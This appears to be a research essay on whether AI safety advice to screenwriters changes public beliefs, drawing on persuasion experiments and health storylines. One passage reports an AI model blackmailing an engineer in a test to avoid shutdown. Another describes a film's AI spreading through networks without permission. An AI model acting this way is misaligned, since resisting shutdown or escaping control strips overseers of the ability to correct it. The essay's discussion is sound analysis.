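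Google is trying to change how films portray AI. In 2025 it began AI on Screen, a programme with Range Media Partners that was to commission short films over 18 months, in the hope of turning some into features. Google's *A short film program to explore AI on screen* describes the aim neutrally, as exploring the emotional and ethical dilemmas of living with intelligent machines. But the Los Angeles Times, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Tries Funding Short Films Showing 'Less Nightmarish' Visions of AI*, reported that the company wanted to move the conversation away from *The Terminator*, *2001* and *Ex Machina*.

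In the first film, *Sweetwater*, Michael Keaton plays a man who visits his childhood home and meets a holographic AI of his dead mother, a celebrity. Google's *AI on Screen premiere* says that such films can "shape our popular imagination" and start conversations about the digital preservation of the dead. That is a real ethical question, but it leaves out the risks that worry AI safety researchers.

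The Future Vision XPRIZE, which Google also backs and which had a Google vice-president among its four judges, produced a similar story on a larger scale. *The Gifted* won in September 2026 from a field of more than 2,500 entries. According to *Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'* (2026), an 11-year-old boy recreates his late mother's voice in code, and something emerges across the town's networks that quietly cares for everyone. The film treats this as a happy ending, but an AI safety researcher would recognise a system that spreads through computer networks without anyone's permission as a standard account of how people lose control of AI.

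If stories change beliefs, companies can use them as easily as campaigners can, regardless of who has the better evidence. Google's spending does not show that the method works, since companies often pay for publicity without measuring its effect. Supporters of advising can reply that someone will influence these films anyway, and that if safety researchers stay away, writers will hear only from the companies.

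Diamandis, who launched the prize, argues in Foresight Institute's *Peter Diamandis on How AI learned to be a villain from Hollywood* that AI systems learn how to behave from dystopian science fiction. His example is Anthropic's AI model Claude, which blackmailed an engineer in a test to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's researchers traced the behaviour to its training data. If he is right, this is a stronger objection to accurate films than to silly ones, because a realistic plot about a model deceiving its testers is closer to something a model could do. But one more script adds almost nothing to decades of such fiction, and AI companies could leave it out of their training data.

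### Jobs and children instead of extinction

Some campaigners for AI regulation think extinction is the wrong subject. The Seismic Foundation, which tries to build public demand for AI policy, published *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues) in November 2025. It argues that people push away reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. It also argues that prominent warnings about extinction have not led to mass mobilisation. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot.

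An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, whereas a rating scale would let them call everything important. Jobs scored highest, followed by children, and existential risk came last. It ranked last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth of six.

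Each participant saw each message about three times on average, so the ranking of these 18 sentences is probably reliable. The ranking of the themes is less reliable, because three sentences can't cover everything that might be said about a theme. One sentence about an AI therapist lowered the average for the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been zero, the middle of the scale. The method also measures preference for each message relative to the others, so existential risk could come last and still persuade people. The survey did not record whether anyone signed a petition or wrote to a politician.

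In the same research's focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs, the winning theme, but rarely connected the threat to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Extinction comes last even though many people worry about powerful AI. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60 per cent of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of it, and 57 per cent of those in their own five-country survey are concerned about its effect on jobs. The two worries are about equally common, but it is unclear which one gets people to act.

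A supporter of advising can reply that a drama may move people in ways a sentence in a survey does not. If people struggle to care about dangers with no connection to their lives, a drama can let them spend an hour with a family they care about. Adam Raine's case shows the power of a single person's story, though it was news, not fiction. Trippenbach and colleagues credit *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, with raising public concern about an existential threat. They attribute this exception to the Second World War, which was still within living memory and whose devastation millions of people had experienced. That may hold for Europe and Japan, but most Americans alive in 1983 were born after the war ended, and bombers had not destroyed any city on the American mainland.

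Their objection is also more to the message than to the use of films. An adviser who accepted it could still help a writer with a storyline about a lonely teenager and a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues expect such concerns to create demand for rules that also reduce the largest risks. That is uncertain, because a law that keeps chatbots away from children needn't restrict what a company trains internally. Viewers could also come to support regulation without learning anything about loss of control.

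### The facts in dispute

Ng and the supporters of advising both assume that films shape what people believe about AI. If viewers learn nothing about the real world from a thriller, *The Terminator* has done no harm and a better version would not help. If they do learn, Kirby's objection depends on whether they pick up false details as easily as true ones. Psychologists have tested this in the laboratory with stories that contain deliberate errors.

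The two sides also disagree about whether drama has ever moved opinion on a danger as large as AI existential risk. Supporters cite films about nuclear war and climate change, and sceptics answer that people already knew what a bomb or a heatwave was. A survey experiment has examined "killer robots" in films, and another study has examined whether warnings of extinction from AI distract people from its present harms, but neither tested a script that an expert had changed.

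Even a real shift in public belief might be too small for a poll to detect. Supporters can then argue that a poll showing no change proves little, but sceptics can reply that an AI safety group would be paying for advice whose success it could never distinguish from failure.

The remaining disagreement is about how much the advice costs. Supporters count only the hour a volunteer spends on the telephone for free, while sceptics include the salaries of the people who spend years getting to know writers, and ask what those people could have achieved by talking directly to voters or legislators.

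## Controlled experiments on learning from fiction

Psychologists have given people stories that contain true and false statements about the world and later tested what they believe. Readers and viewers learn both the true statements and the false ones. It is less certain how much they learn at home, outside an experiment.

### Errors planted in short stories

Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, gave people short stories containing claims about the real world, some of them false, and tested their knowledge after a short delay. A character might mention, for example, that St Petersburg is the capital of Russia. Readers used the stories to answer the questions, even when a story contradicted a fairly well-known fact. In a later paper, also called *Learning facts from fiction*, Marsh, Balota and Roediger gave similar stories to younger adults, older adults and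 people with early dementia. Correct facts in the stories improved every group's test results, and healthy older adults also picked up the errors, so the effect is not limited to students.

Warning readers that fiction contains errors does little to stop them learning those errors. Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, told students that the stories contained errors, and the students relied on the stories just as much. The warning also failed with stories written for eleven-year-olds, although easier prose should leave readers more attention for checking. Readers learned fewer errors only when they had to look for a mistake after every sentence, which people watching a thriller don't do. Even these readers repeated 5 per cent of the errors they had noticed, according to a summary by Dreyer (2013).

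In an experiment at the University of Cologne, 58 people read a 19-page story about a kidnapping that contained eight true remarks about the world and eight false ones, on subjects such as whether exercise is good for the heart. Another 23 read an unrelated story. About half the participants rated their agreement with statements on a nine-point scale immediately afterward, and the rest did so two weeks later. The false remarks moved readers away from the truth by 0.34 points immediately and by 0.61 after two weeks. The true remarks had no reliable effect at either time, probably because readers already believed them.

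On familiar subjects, then, a mistake may change more minds than a correct detail does. But few viewers know how a company trains or tests an AI model. They can therefore learn more from a correct detail about AI, though they are also less able to spot a mistake.

### History films and *The Core*

In *Using Popular Films to Enhance Classroom Learning*, Butler, Zaromb and colleagues (2009) had psychology students, 54 of them according to Education Week (2009), study accurate texts on historical topics and watch clips from popular films about the same events. Each clip agreed with the text on some points and contradicted it on others. A week later, the students answered questions about the texts. Watching a clip improved their answers on the points where it agreed with the text. Where the two conflicted, students sometimes gave the film's version and, according to The Psychologist, believed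 they had read it in the text.

Before a clip, some students received a general warning that popular films can be inaccurate, but it did not protect them from being misled. Others received a specific warning that identified the error and gave the correct version. In WashU's *Historical movies help students learn*, Butler says a specific warning "completely negated" the misleading effect. According to Scientific American's *We're Only Human*, these students remembered the film's version as false and recalled the true one when asked.

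Asking viewers to find the errors themselves is no substitute for pointing them out. Umanath, Butler and Marsh (2012) told some students to watch for inaccuracies in history films, and those students learned as much misinformation as the others. In *The Impact of Science Fiction Films on Student Interest in Science* (2010), college students who critiqued science fiction films for accuracy reported that the exercise improved their understanding. But that finding relies on self-reports, and the students who misremembered the history texts also thought they were right.

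The closest classroom parallel to a science fiction film made with expert advice is *The Core*, a disaster film in which the Earth's magnetic field fails. In *The Impact of Science Fiction Film on Student Understanding of Science*, Barnett, Wagner and colleagues (2006) followed 82 eighth-grade pupils, aged about 13 or 14, in five classes taught by the same teacher. All five classes took a four-week unit on the Earth's interior, earthquakes and magnetism. At the end, the teacher showed the film to three classes while the other two finished their coursework.

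The groups had done equally well on a test before the unit. Afterwards, 64 per cent of the pupils who saw the film knew that the centre of the Earth is solid, compared with 94 per cent of the others. In interviews two weeks later, scored out of four, the film group did worse on what the magnetic field does (2.3 against 3.5) but better on what causes it (3.9 against 3.0).

The film's hero, a geophysics professor called Keyes, accounts for much of this pattern. He correctly explains that moving liquid metal in the outer core generates the Earth's magnetic field, and the pupils remembered it. He also describes the Earth's layers correctly, using a peach as a model. Then he burns the peach with a lit aerosol spray to show what the Sun's microwaves would do to a planet without a magnetic field. The field deflects charged particles and has no effect on microwaves, but pupils repeated the claim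 that it blocks them. One pupil, asked why, recalled that Keyes had described the inside of the Earth correctly: "he got that right so I guess I thought that was right too".

The study has serious weaknesses. It included only five classes, and the researchers did not assign them to the film at random. Of the 19 test questions, only the one about the solid centre showed a statistically significant difference at the usual threshold, and chance alone would produce about one such result in 19. The interviews are more convincing, because pupils cited particular scenes. Of the 22 who had seen the film, 19 mentioned it when they explained the magnetic field, although they had built a scale model of the Earth in class.

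Accurate dialogue also did not help pupils with the question about the solid centre. Keyes describes the Earth's structure correctly on screen, but pupils who heard him did worse on that question than those who had not. An adviser who corrects a line may still not know what the audience will remember of it.

### Beliefs that a story only implies

Experiments on explicit errors cover only part of what a film might teach, because films rarely state their most important claims aloud. Viewers of *The Terminator* could come to believe that a dangerous machine must hate people without any character saying so.

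Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, studied beliefs that a story implies. Students read "Murder at the Mall", a true account of a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. The story does not argue about how hospitals should supervise patients. Afterwards, the students rated their absorption in the story on 15 items, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it", and answered questions about their beliefs.

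In Green and Brock's first experiment, with 97 students, the more absorbed readers scored 96 out of 120 on an index of support for restricting psychiatric patients, and the less absorbed scored 87. In the third experiment, with 274 students, the gap was only about three points and could have been due to chance, but the more absorbed readers did think that stabbings were more common and that the world was less just. In the second experiment, Green and Brock asked 69 students to circle anything in the story that rang false. The more absorbed readers circled about four passages on average, and the others more than ten.

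Green and Brock told some readers that the story was a newspaper report and others that it was a short story. In the third experiment, they told a further group that it was a doctor's dream. The labels made almost no difference to how absorbed readers were or to what they believed afterwards, though among readers who remembered their label, the supposed news report was slightly more persuasive on a few measures. Knowing that a film is fiction therefore does little to stop it from influencing what its audience believes, and a line in the credits saying that the events are invented would probably not add much.

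The first three experiments compared people who had all read the same story, so readers who already held its beliefs might have found it more absorbing. Green and Brock checked this with 50 students who had answered the belief questions five to nine weeks earlier and found that prior beliefs did not predict absorption. In a fourth experiment, with 258 students and a different story, they gave some readers instructions designed to make them less absorbed. Those readers took on fewer of the story's beliefs, which is better evidence that absorption itself affects beliefs.

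Stories can also change moral judgements. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three randomised experiments on dystopian fiction, in which a cruel elite rules and the heroes rebel. According to Jones and Paris's article for Good Authority, the participants were 272 adults recruited online and more than 700 college-age people. In the first experiment, some people read an extract from *The Hunger Games* or *Divergent* and watched scenes from the film version. Their agreement that violent protest and armed rebellion could be justified was about eight percentage points higher than in a group that saw nothing.

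Violence on screen did not explain the result. In the second experiment, violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films had no significant effect, while the dystopian film again increased support for rebellion. The third compared a dystopian story with news reports and footage of real protests in Thailand, in which government forces fired tear gas and water cannon at crowds. The news had little effect on attitudes, but people who saw the dystopian story were seven to eight points more willing to justify violence than those who saw the news. The fiction did not reduce political trust or people's sense that they could influence politics. Jones and Paris think dystopian fiction is very unlikely to send anyone into the streets by itself.

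*The Hunger Games* had its effect through a plot in which the rulers are wicked and resistance is heroic, not through a factual error that a scientist could correct. An adviser who persuades a writer to replace a vengeful robot with a reckless AI company may give viewers a more accurate idea of where the danger comes from. But if the company's executives become the story's tyrants, the script might also make violence against AI developers seem more acceptable. Jones and Paris did not test this, but the possibility is a good reason for an AI safety group to review the whole plot and not just the technical scenes.

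### How large the average effect is

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate, giving more weight to the more precise ones. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) pooled 37 studies of beliefs, with 7,376 participants, and found a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that agreed with it. For attitudes, the correlation was 0.19. These figures correspond to a d between 0.3 and 0.4, roughly halfway between the conventional small and medium effects. The abstract also reports that comparisons between fictional and factual stories gave mixed results.

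The newest meta-analysis is more relevant to screenwriters because it covers only radio, television, film and podcasts. Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, collected 77 randomised experiments with 24,380 participants, nearly three-quarters of them from papers on the United States. Compared with no message or an unrelated one, a story moved beliefs by 0.32 standard deviations, attitudes by 0.28 and behaviour by 0.21, with an average of 0.24 over all outcomes.

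Suppose half of an audience would agree that AI could deceive its developers without seeing a particular film. If the film moved that belief by the average amount, 59 per cent would agree after watching it, a rise of 9 percentage points. The table shows the same conversion for each experimental setting.

| Setting | Average effect (d) | 95 per cent range | Agreement after the story, starting from 50 per cent |
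|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.32 | 0.19 to 0.46 | 63 per cent |
| Online | 0.28 | −0.02 to 0.57 | 61 per cent |
| Field | 0.11 | −0.08 to 0.30 | 54 per cent |
| All settings | 0.24 | 0.14 to 0.33 | 59 per cent |

The field experiments come closest to ordinary viewing, and their average effect is about a third of the laboratory figure. The range around that average includes zero, so these experiments alone do not establish that stories persuade people in everyday conditions. The field and laboratory experiments also differed in subject matter and kind of drama, so it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the laboratory itself.

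Stories have a smaller advantage when researchers compare them with plain explanations of the same point. Rahmani and colleagues found 14 such comparisons, and the average difference for beliefs was almost exactly zero, although the range was wide. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, also found no significant advantage on beliefs, but found one on attitudes and intentions. According to *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, a meta-analysis of health messages, statistics change beliefs and attitudes more, while stories change intentions more. The evidence on attitudes is inconsistent, but none of these analyses gives an AI safety group reason to expect a drama to correct a mistaken belief better than a clear explanation, once people are paying attention.

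A drama may attract people who would never read the explanation. In several of the experiments that Rahmani and colleagues reviewed, participants enjoyed the story more than the factual version. However, none of the reviewed experiments that compared the two formats let people choose whether to watch, so the idea that stories reach a wider public remains plausible but untested by this research.

Findings on how long the effects last seem to conflict. In the Cologne experiment, errors misled readers more after two weeks than immediately, perhaps because readers remembered a claim but forgot that it came from a story. But only 29 readers of the kidnapping story answered at each time, and the two groups were different people. Rahmani and colleagues found average effects of 0.27 immediately and 0.20 after delays of a week to two years. Almost every study that measured both short-term and long-term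 effects found a decline, as did the trial of the *Madam Secretary* climate episode.

Oschatz and Marker pooled 14 studies that tested people immediately and again later, on average after two months and at most after six. The advantage of a story over a non-narrative message was 0.14 at first and 0.16 later. Oschatz and Marker prefer the explanation that the effects of both fade at the same rate, which keeps the gap between them steady, so the result doesn't show that a story's effect lasts undiminished. For a single film, the safest assumption is that the effect fades gradually, with some of the change remaining after weeks or months.

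### Whether accuracy prevents harm

These experiments give advisers a reason to correct errors even if accurate stories are no more persuasive. If viewers absorb errors as readily as truths, removing a false claim from a script stops some of them from learning it. A specific warning would also work, but people watching television at home have no teacher to give one. An adviser can fix the error once, before anyone sees it. If the writer replaces it with a true statement, some viewers will learn that instead, as the pupils who watched *The Core* learned what causes the magnetic field.

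If 10 million people watched an episode containing a false claim about AI, and the claim had the average effect found in field experiments, about 450,000 of them would believe it because of the episode. The true figure could be close to zero or more than a million, and some viewers would forget the claim within weeks. Still, preventing even a fraction of those mistaken beliefs would be worth an hour on the telephone with a writer.

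There is less evidence that accuracy makes a story more persuasive. Rahmani and colleagues compared dramas made to inform or influence an audience with ordinary entertainment and found nearly identical average effects, 0.23 and 0.24. The comparison is indirect, because the two groups covered different subjects and purpose-made dramas are not necessarily more accurate. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, Green (2004) found that the students most absorbed in a story also thought it more realistic. Accuracy might therefore help by making a story feel real, but absorption may equally have made the students less critical.

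The case for preventing harm is weaker when the false idea is the premise of the film. The planted errors in these experiments were small and separate, so a writer could correct any of them without changing the plot. A film's plot depends on its premise, so when the premise is false, an adviser may be able to correct only the details around it. The responses of the pupils who watched *The Core* suggest that this could make matters worse, as Kirby warned. They trusted Keyes on microwaves partly because he was right about the Earth's layers. The evidence is thin, though, since nobody showed the pupils a version in which Keyes got the geology wrong. An adviser facing a writer who will not change a false premise should nonetheless be cautious about making the rest of the film more convincing.

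Errors in a film could do more or less harm at home than in a classroom. When a teacher shows a film at the end of a science unit, pupils may reasonably assume that she approves of it, and they expect questions afterwards. People at home may be looking at their phones and have no test to prepare for, so they probably learn less from any single scene. But Butler's students had just studied the correct version, and some still remembered the film's version, whereas someone who watches a thriller about AI usually has no accurate text to compare it with.

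Laboratory experiments also measure what people learn from one story, usually about something they have not thought about much, whereas viewers at home have seen many films about robots. An adviser therefore prevents more harm by correcting a claim that is new to viewers, such as what a company's safety test can detect or whether engineers can simply switch a system off.

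## Health storylines written with expert advice

The best evidence outside the laboratory on storylines written with expert advice comes from health campaigners, who have been surveying the audiences of television dramas since the 1990s. Their studies cover HIV, contraception, diet and organ donation, and in most of them people chose to watch at home. The organisations that gave or paid for the advice usually took part in the evaluation too.

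### A randomised trial of *MTV Shuga*

The strongest of these studies took place in Nigeria. *MTV Shuga* is a drama series that mixes stories about young Africans with information on HIV and sexual violence. In *The Entertaining Way to Behavioral Change*, the economists Banerjee, La Ferrara and Orozco-Olvera tested its third season on 4,986 people aged 18 to 25 in seven towns. Each person attended two 90-minute screenings in a community centre or school. The design is summarised in *Improving youth sexual health through educational entertainment* by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials of social programmes. Of the 80 venues, 26 chosen at random showed an unrelated television series, 27 showed *Shuga*, and 27 showed *Shuga* with extra material about what other young people believed.

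Eight months later, people who had seen *Shuga* were twice as likely to get an HIV test, but the absolute increase was small. The Communication Initiative puts it at 3.1 percentage points when the researchers counted vouchers and 2.5 points when they asked participants, so testing rose from about three people in a hundred to six. Women who had seen the series were also 55 per cent less likely to test positive for chlamydia, according to Paramount's *In Nigeria, MTV Shuga Inspires Healthier Behavior with Engaging Storylines*. Paramount owns MTV and has an interest in the result, but a laboratory test does not depend on what participants remember or want to admit.

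The extra material about other young people's beliefs made no significant difference, so the drama seems to have worked by itself. Viewers who felt more involved in the story changed more, as transportation theory predicts. The Gates Foundation and a World Bank fund with British government support paid for the trial, according to Bizcommunity.

The *Shuga* trial tests entertainment-education more than expert advice. The show's makers wanted to teach people about HIV, so nobody had to persuade a reluctant writer to keep the message in. The audience had also agreed to come to a hall and watch, so the trial didn't test whether the show could reach people. The researchers randomised 80 venues, and people in one venue can influence each other, so the trial is less precise than if they had randomised the 4,986 participants individually.

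An American experiment comes closer to what an adviser does, because it compared two versions of the same storyline. Hollywood, Health & Society's *Projects and Publications* (2019) describes the study, which used an abortion storyline from the ABC drama *American Crime*. One version made the character seem responsible for her situation, and the other blamed her circumstances. People who saw her as responsible were more likely to say that women who have abortions are "to blame". People who saw the other version felt more compassion for such women. The researchers did not test whether an expert's advice would have produced either version, but they showed that changing where a plot places blame can change what viewers think of real people.

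### Calls to an AIDS hotline

In August 2001 the soap opera *The Bold and the Beautiful*, which had about 5.7 million American viewers, ran a storyline about a character with HIV. The network showed the national AIDS hotline's toll-free number after two of the episodes. *Increases in Calls to the CDC National STD and AIDS Hotline* (Kennedy, O'Leary and colleagues, 2004) reported that attempted calls rose sharply on both days, during the half-hour broadcast and just after it. The larger spike, at 5,313 attempts, was the biggest of the year, according to Hollywood, Health & Society. The next biggest, at 4,570, came on National HIV Testing Day, when the media publicised the hotline number heavily.

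The hotline's records show what people did at the time, and it is hard to think of anything besides the broadcast that would have led thousands of them to call in that particular hour. The records can't separate the effect of the story from that of the phone number on the screen. Still, the same number drew fewer calls when it appeared on MTV, BET and *60 Minutes*, which suggests that the story helped. The callers were a small minority of the audience, with about one call attempt for every 1,100 viewers.

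Three of the five authors worked for the CDC. The hotline was the CDC's, and the agency was then funding Hollywood, Health & Society. A fourth author worked at the Norman Lear Center, where the programme is based. Their stake in the result matters less than it would in a survey, because nobody had to judge what a caller meant.

### What viewers of *ER* and *Grey's Anatomy* remembered

The Kaiser Family Foundation, an American health charity, studied whether viewers learn facts from a drama and how long they remember them. Mollyann Brodie and colleagues published the first results in *Health Affairs* in 2001, and the foundation's *The Impact of TV's Health Content* (2002) summarises them. A writer and producer on the hospital series *ER* told the researchers about upcoming storylines. Brodie's co-author Neal Baer, a producer, later mentored the winner of the BlueSky scriptwriting contest.

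In the *ER* episode of 10 April 1997, a victim of date rape asks what she can do to avoid pregnancy. The scene lasts almost three minutes and discusses emergency contraception for about twenty seconds. Interviewers telephoned random national samples of regular *ER* viewers the week before the episode, the week after, and two and a half months later. Each sample was new, so the first interview could not have prompted the later answers.

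Before the *ER* episode, 50 per cent of regular viewers knew that a woman can do something to prevent pregnancy after unprotected sex. A week after it, 67 per cent knew, and one in five of those who had watched the episode and heard of emergency contraception named the show as a source without prompting. By the third survey, the figure had fallen back to 50 per cent. Each survey had a margin of error of five or six points, so a little of the gain might have lasted, but most of it had disappeared.

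Kaiser repeated the exercise in 2000 with a scene of less than a minute about human papillomavirus (HPV), the sexually transmitted infection that can cause cervical cancer. This time more of the gain lasted, though Kaiser waited only six weeks before the final survey.

Kaiser itself planted the health fact in *Grey's Anatomy*. Its researchers met the show's writers, along with an obstetrician and a young HIV-positive woman who had recently had a healthy baby, according to CBS News' *Grey's Anatomy Raises Health Awareness*. In the resulting episode, a pregnant woman with HIV at first demands an abortion. Two characters repeatedly say that, with treatment, she has a 98 per cent chance of having a baby without the virus. KFF's *Television as a Health Educator* (2008) describes the same design of three national telephone surveys. Each survey had a separate sample of 500 regular viewers, according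 to SIECUS's *The Effectiveness of Placing Health Information in Popular TV Shows*.

| Programme and question | Before | One week after | Last survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ER*, 1997: knew that emergency contraception exists | 50 per cent | 67 per cent | 50 per cent (two and a half months) |
| *ER*, 2000: had heard of HPV | 24 per cent | 47 per cent | 38 per cent (six weeks) |
| *ER*, 2000: could define HPV correctly | 9 per cent | 28 per cent | 16 per cent (six weeks) |
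| *Grey's Anatomy*, 2008: knew the chance of a healthy baby | 15 per cent | 61 per cent | 45 per cent (six weeks) |
| *Grey's Anatomy*, 2008: thought it irresponsible for a woman with HIV to have a baby | 61 per cent | 31 per cent | 47 per cent (six weeks) |

The *Grey's Anatomy* result is the largest in this literature. The share of viewers who knew the fact rose by 46 points, whereas the average effect that Rahmani and colleagues found across experiments would move an evenly split audience by 9. The episode had 17.5 million viewers, and Kaiser calculated that more than 8 million of them had learned the fact. By the same arithmetic, about 5 million still knew it six weeks later. The episode also changed an attitude, and about half of that change lasted.

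This fact was easy to teach because few viewers knew it beforehand, nobody had a reason to dispute it, and the correct survey answer was the number the characters had just repeated. Kaiser concluded from the *ER* surveys that repetition is the key to remembering. The contrast between *Grey's Anatomy* and a twenty-second mention fits that conclusion, although the surveys covered different subjects and were done at different intervals after the episodes. In autumn 2005, *ER* and *Grey's Anatomy* both ran storylines about an inherited breast cancer gene, and people who had seen both knew more about the gene, according to Hollywood, Health & Society.

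Kaiser surveyed only regular viewers, so it had no comparison group. A study of another *ER* storyline shows how much difference a comparison group can make. In 2004 the show's writers asked Hollywood, Health & Society about heart disease in overweight teenagers. They spoke to a CDC expert by telephone and later met a group of specialists. Over three episodes, doctors treat an overweight boy called Elgin for high blood pressure and tell him to eat better and exercise. The phrase "5 A Day", a slogan for eating five servings of fruit and vegetables, comes up briefly in the last episode.

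Valente, Murphy and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluating a Minor Storyline on ER*, asked 807 television viewers what the phrase meant, before and after the broadcasts. Correct answers rose by 8.1 percentage points among the 421 who had watched the storyline and by 5.9 points among the 386 who had not. The rise among non-viewers probably occurred because the first questionnaire had made people curious or because public campaigns against obesity were running at the same time. That leaves 2.2 points for the storyline, just over a quarter of the rise among viewers, and the link between watching and knowledge in this sample was not statistically significant.

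Valente and colleagues point out that even 2.2 percentage points is a lot of people when a show has 24.8 million viewers. That would be about 550,000, and the advice consisted of a telephone call, a briefing and some leaflets. The study found no link between watching and attitudes to nutrition. Men knew less than women at the start and seemed to learn more.

Viewers were also much more likely to report that they had exercised more, seen a doctor or taken some other step. This finding is weak, because the question asked what people had done "after seeing something on ER", which favours those who watch the show. Some answers were probably also careless, since 12 per cent of the people with no recorded exposure to the show reported some action. The CDC and the National Cancer Institute paid for the study, and the researchers worked at the University of Southern California, which also houses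 Hollywood, Health & Society.

This doesn't invalidate Kaiser's findings. News coverage could hardly have quadrupled knowledge of an obscure fact about HIV in two weeks. The 17-point gain in awareness of emergency contraception is more open to doubt, although a gain from another source probably wouldn't have disappeared by the summer.

### Organ donation and *The Pitt*

Television dramas also teach viewers things that are wrong. In 2009 Susan Morgan, Lauren Movius and Michael Cody published a study of organ donation storylines on the crime series *Numb3rs* and other dramas in the 2005–06 season. Viewers learned from every drama, including the inaccurate material, according to Hollywood, Health & Society, which lists the study among its own evaluations. The laboratory experiments on planted errors found the same.

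Accuracy alone did not persuade viewers to become donors. Non-donors were more likely to decide to donate if the drama openly encouraged it and if the characters explained how they had become donors and discussed the merits. After the *Numb3rs* episode, 10 per cent of the non-donors who had seen it said they intended to sign up. Morgan and colleagues recruited people through the shows' websites, fan sites and chat rooms, so the participants were more enthusiastic about the shows than ordinary viewers. Nobody checked whether those who intended to sign up did so.

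The fullest recent evaluation is of *The Pitt*, which follows one shift in a Pittsburgh emergency department over 15 episodes. Hollywood, Health & Society advised on every episode of the first season and connected the writers with experts, including a palliative care doctor and a transplant coordinator. The Norman Lear Center then studied two storylines. In episodes 2 to 8, the parents of Nick, a brain-dead 19-year-old, struggle over whether to donate his organs and finally agree to do so. In episodes 1 to 4, the adult children of a dying man have doctors put him on a breathing tube against his written wishes, watch him suffer, and then let him die.

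The survey took place in June and July 2025 and covered 1,409 adults with access to HBO Max. Of these, 709 had seen at least three episodes, including 324 who had seen all fifteen, and 700 had seen none. The researchers excluded anyone who had seen only one or two episodes and required viewers to answer at least two of four questions about the show correctly.

People who had seen a storyline were two to three times as likely as those who hadn't to have looked for or shared information on its subject. Among people who saw the organ donation storyline, 26.9 per cent had looked for information about donation and 17.2 per cent had posted about it on social media. For end-of-life planning, the figures were 38.8 and 15.3 per cent. Viewers, especially black viewers, also had more favourable attitudes and stronger intentions. The end-of-life storyline had no significant effect on white viewers' intentions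 to write a living will or to name someone to make medical decisions for them.

People chose whether to watch. Of those who saw the end of the organ donation storyline, 52.4 per cent had a university degree, against 36.5 per cent of those who saw none of it. Those who saw the end were also richer, more liberal, more interested in television and more likely to have already taken a step such as registering as a donor or making a living will. The researchers adjusted for eleven such differences, but not for others such as having a sick parent, which could lead someone both to watch a hospital drama and to look up living wills.

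The timing adds to the problem because respondents reported what they had done in 2025, while the season ran from January to April. A viewer who read about organ donation in January and first watched the show in March would count as having acted, although the show could not have been the reason.

#### People who missed the ending did more

People who had seen only part of a storyline were more likely to have looked for information or shared it than those who had seen its conclusion, contrary to what the researchers expected. For the organ donation storyline, 466 people had seen episode 8, in which the parents agree, and 230 had seen earlier episodes but not that one.

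The Norman Lear Center explains this through emotion. People who saw the endings were more likely to feel sadness or empathy, and those who felt either were less likely to act. People who missed the endings were more likely to feel hope and to identify with the relative who later changes her mind, and those who felt hope or identified with her were more likely to act. The researchers suggest that hope makes people feel capable of acting and sadness makes them feel less capable, but they did not measure how capable people felt.

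This could be right. Someone who has just watched a family say goodbye may want to turn off the television, not fill in a form. But the researchers looked for the explanation after they had seen the result, and all the evidence for it comes from the same survey, so it shows only that certain feelings and actions went together. Oddly, people who had never seen Nick's mother change her mind identified with her more than people who had. Sadness and empathy are also hard to separate, since only 30 per cent of people reported one without the other.

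A simpler explanation is that the two groups were different kinds of people. Those who missed the end of the organ donation storyline were 39 years old on average, and 42 per cent were women. Those who saw it were 51 on average, and 56 per cent were women. Younger people probably post more on social media whatever they watch. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but perhaps not for everything associated with them. Careless answers could also produce the pattern, because someone ticking boxes at random would probably tick some episodes but not the final one, and would also tick some actions they never took.

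Whatever the reason, the reversal weakens the claim that the storylines caused the actions. If a story makes people act, those who see more of it should normally act more, and researchers who can't randomise often treat that pattern as evidence of cause. Here only attitudes followed the pattern, while people who saw part of the story were more active than those who saw all of it. If selection can produce that difference, it could also make viewers as a whole look more active than non-viewers.

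Another study by the same team provides better evidence about the end-of-life storyline. The team randomly assigned people who did not watch *A Million Little Things* or *The Gentle Art of Swedish Death Cleaning* to see short clips of an end-of-life storyline or of something else. Those who saw the end-of-life clips were more likely to talk to their families about the care they wanted. This makes it more plausible that *The Pitt* had some effect, but does not show how large it was.

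The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation paid for the evaluation of *The Pitt*, and the center that carried it out also runs the programme that advised the show. The full report discusses the reversal, but the short public summary leaves it out. Later coverage overstated the findings. TheWrap's headline said that the show "Boosts Organ Donation Sign-Ups", though the survey recorded what people intended, not whether they registered. In Britain, NHS Organ Donation's *Emmy Award-winning Star and Producer of The Pitt, Noah Wyle, asks people to consider organ donation* reported that 26.9 per cent of viewers said the show had made them more likely to seek information, but the survey measured only whether they had sought it that year.

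Registration records would have been a better measure. In July 2025, while the survey was under way, *The New York Times* reported that surgical teams had begun preparing to remove organs from patients who still showed signs of life. More than 5,400 people left California's donor register in the following weeks, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *The Health Divide* (2026). If a newspaper story can visibly change a state register, a drama with 10 million viewers might too, and researchers could look for a change in the weeks after Nick's parents agree.

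### From health to AI

Health storylines suggest that an adviser can help teach a large audience one fact, which they remember for a few weeks, and that a small share of them will act on it if the programme tells them how. How far this applies to AI existential risk depends on whether a story about AI can give its audience a similar fact to learn and a similar action to take.

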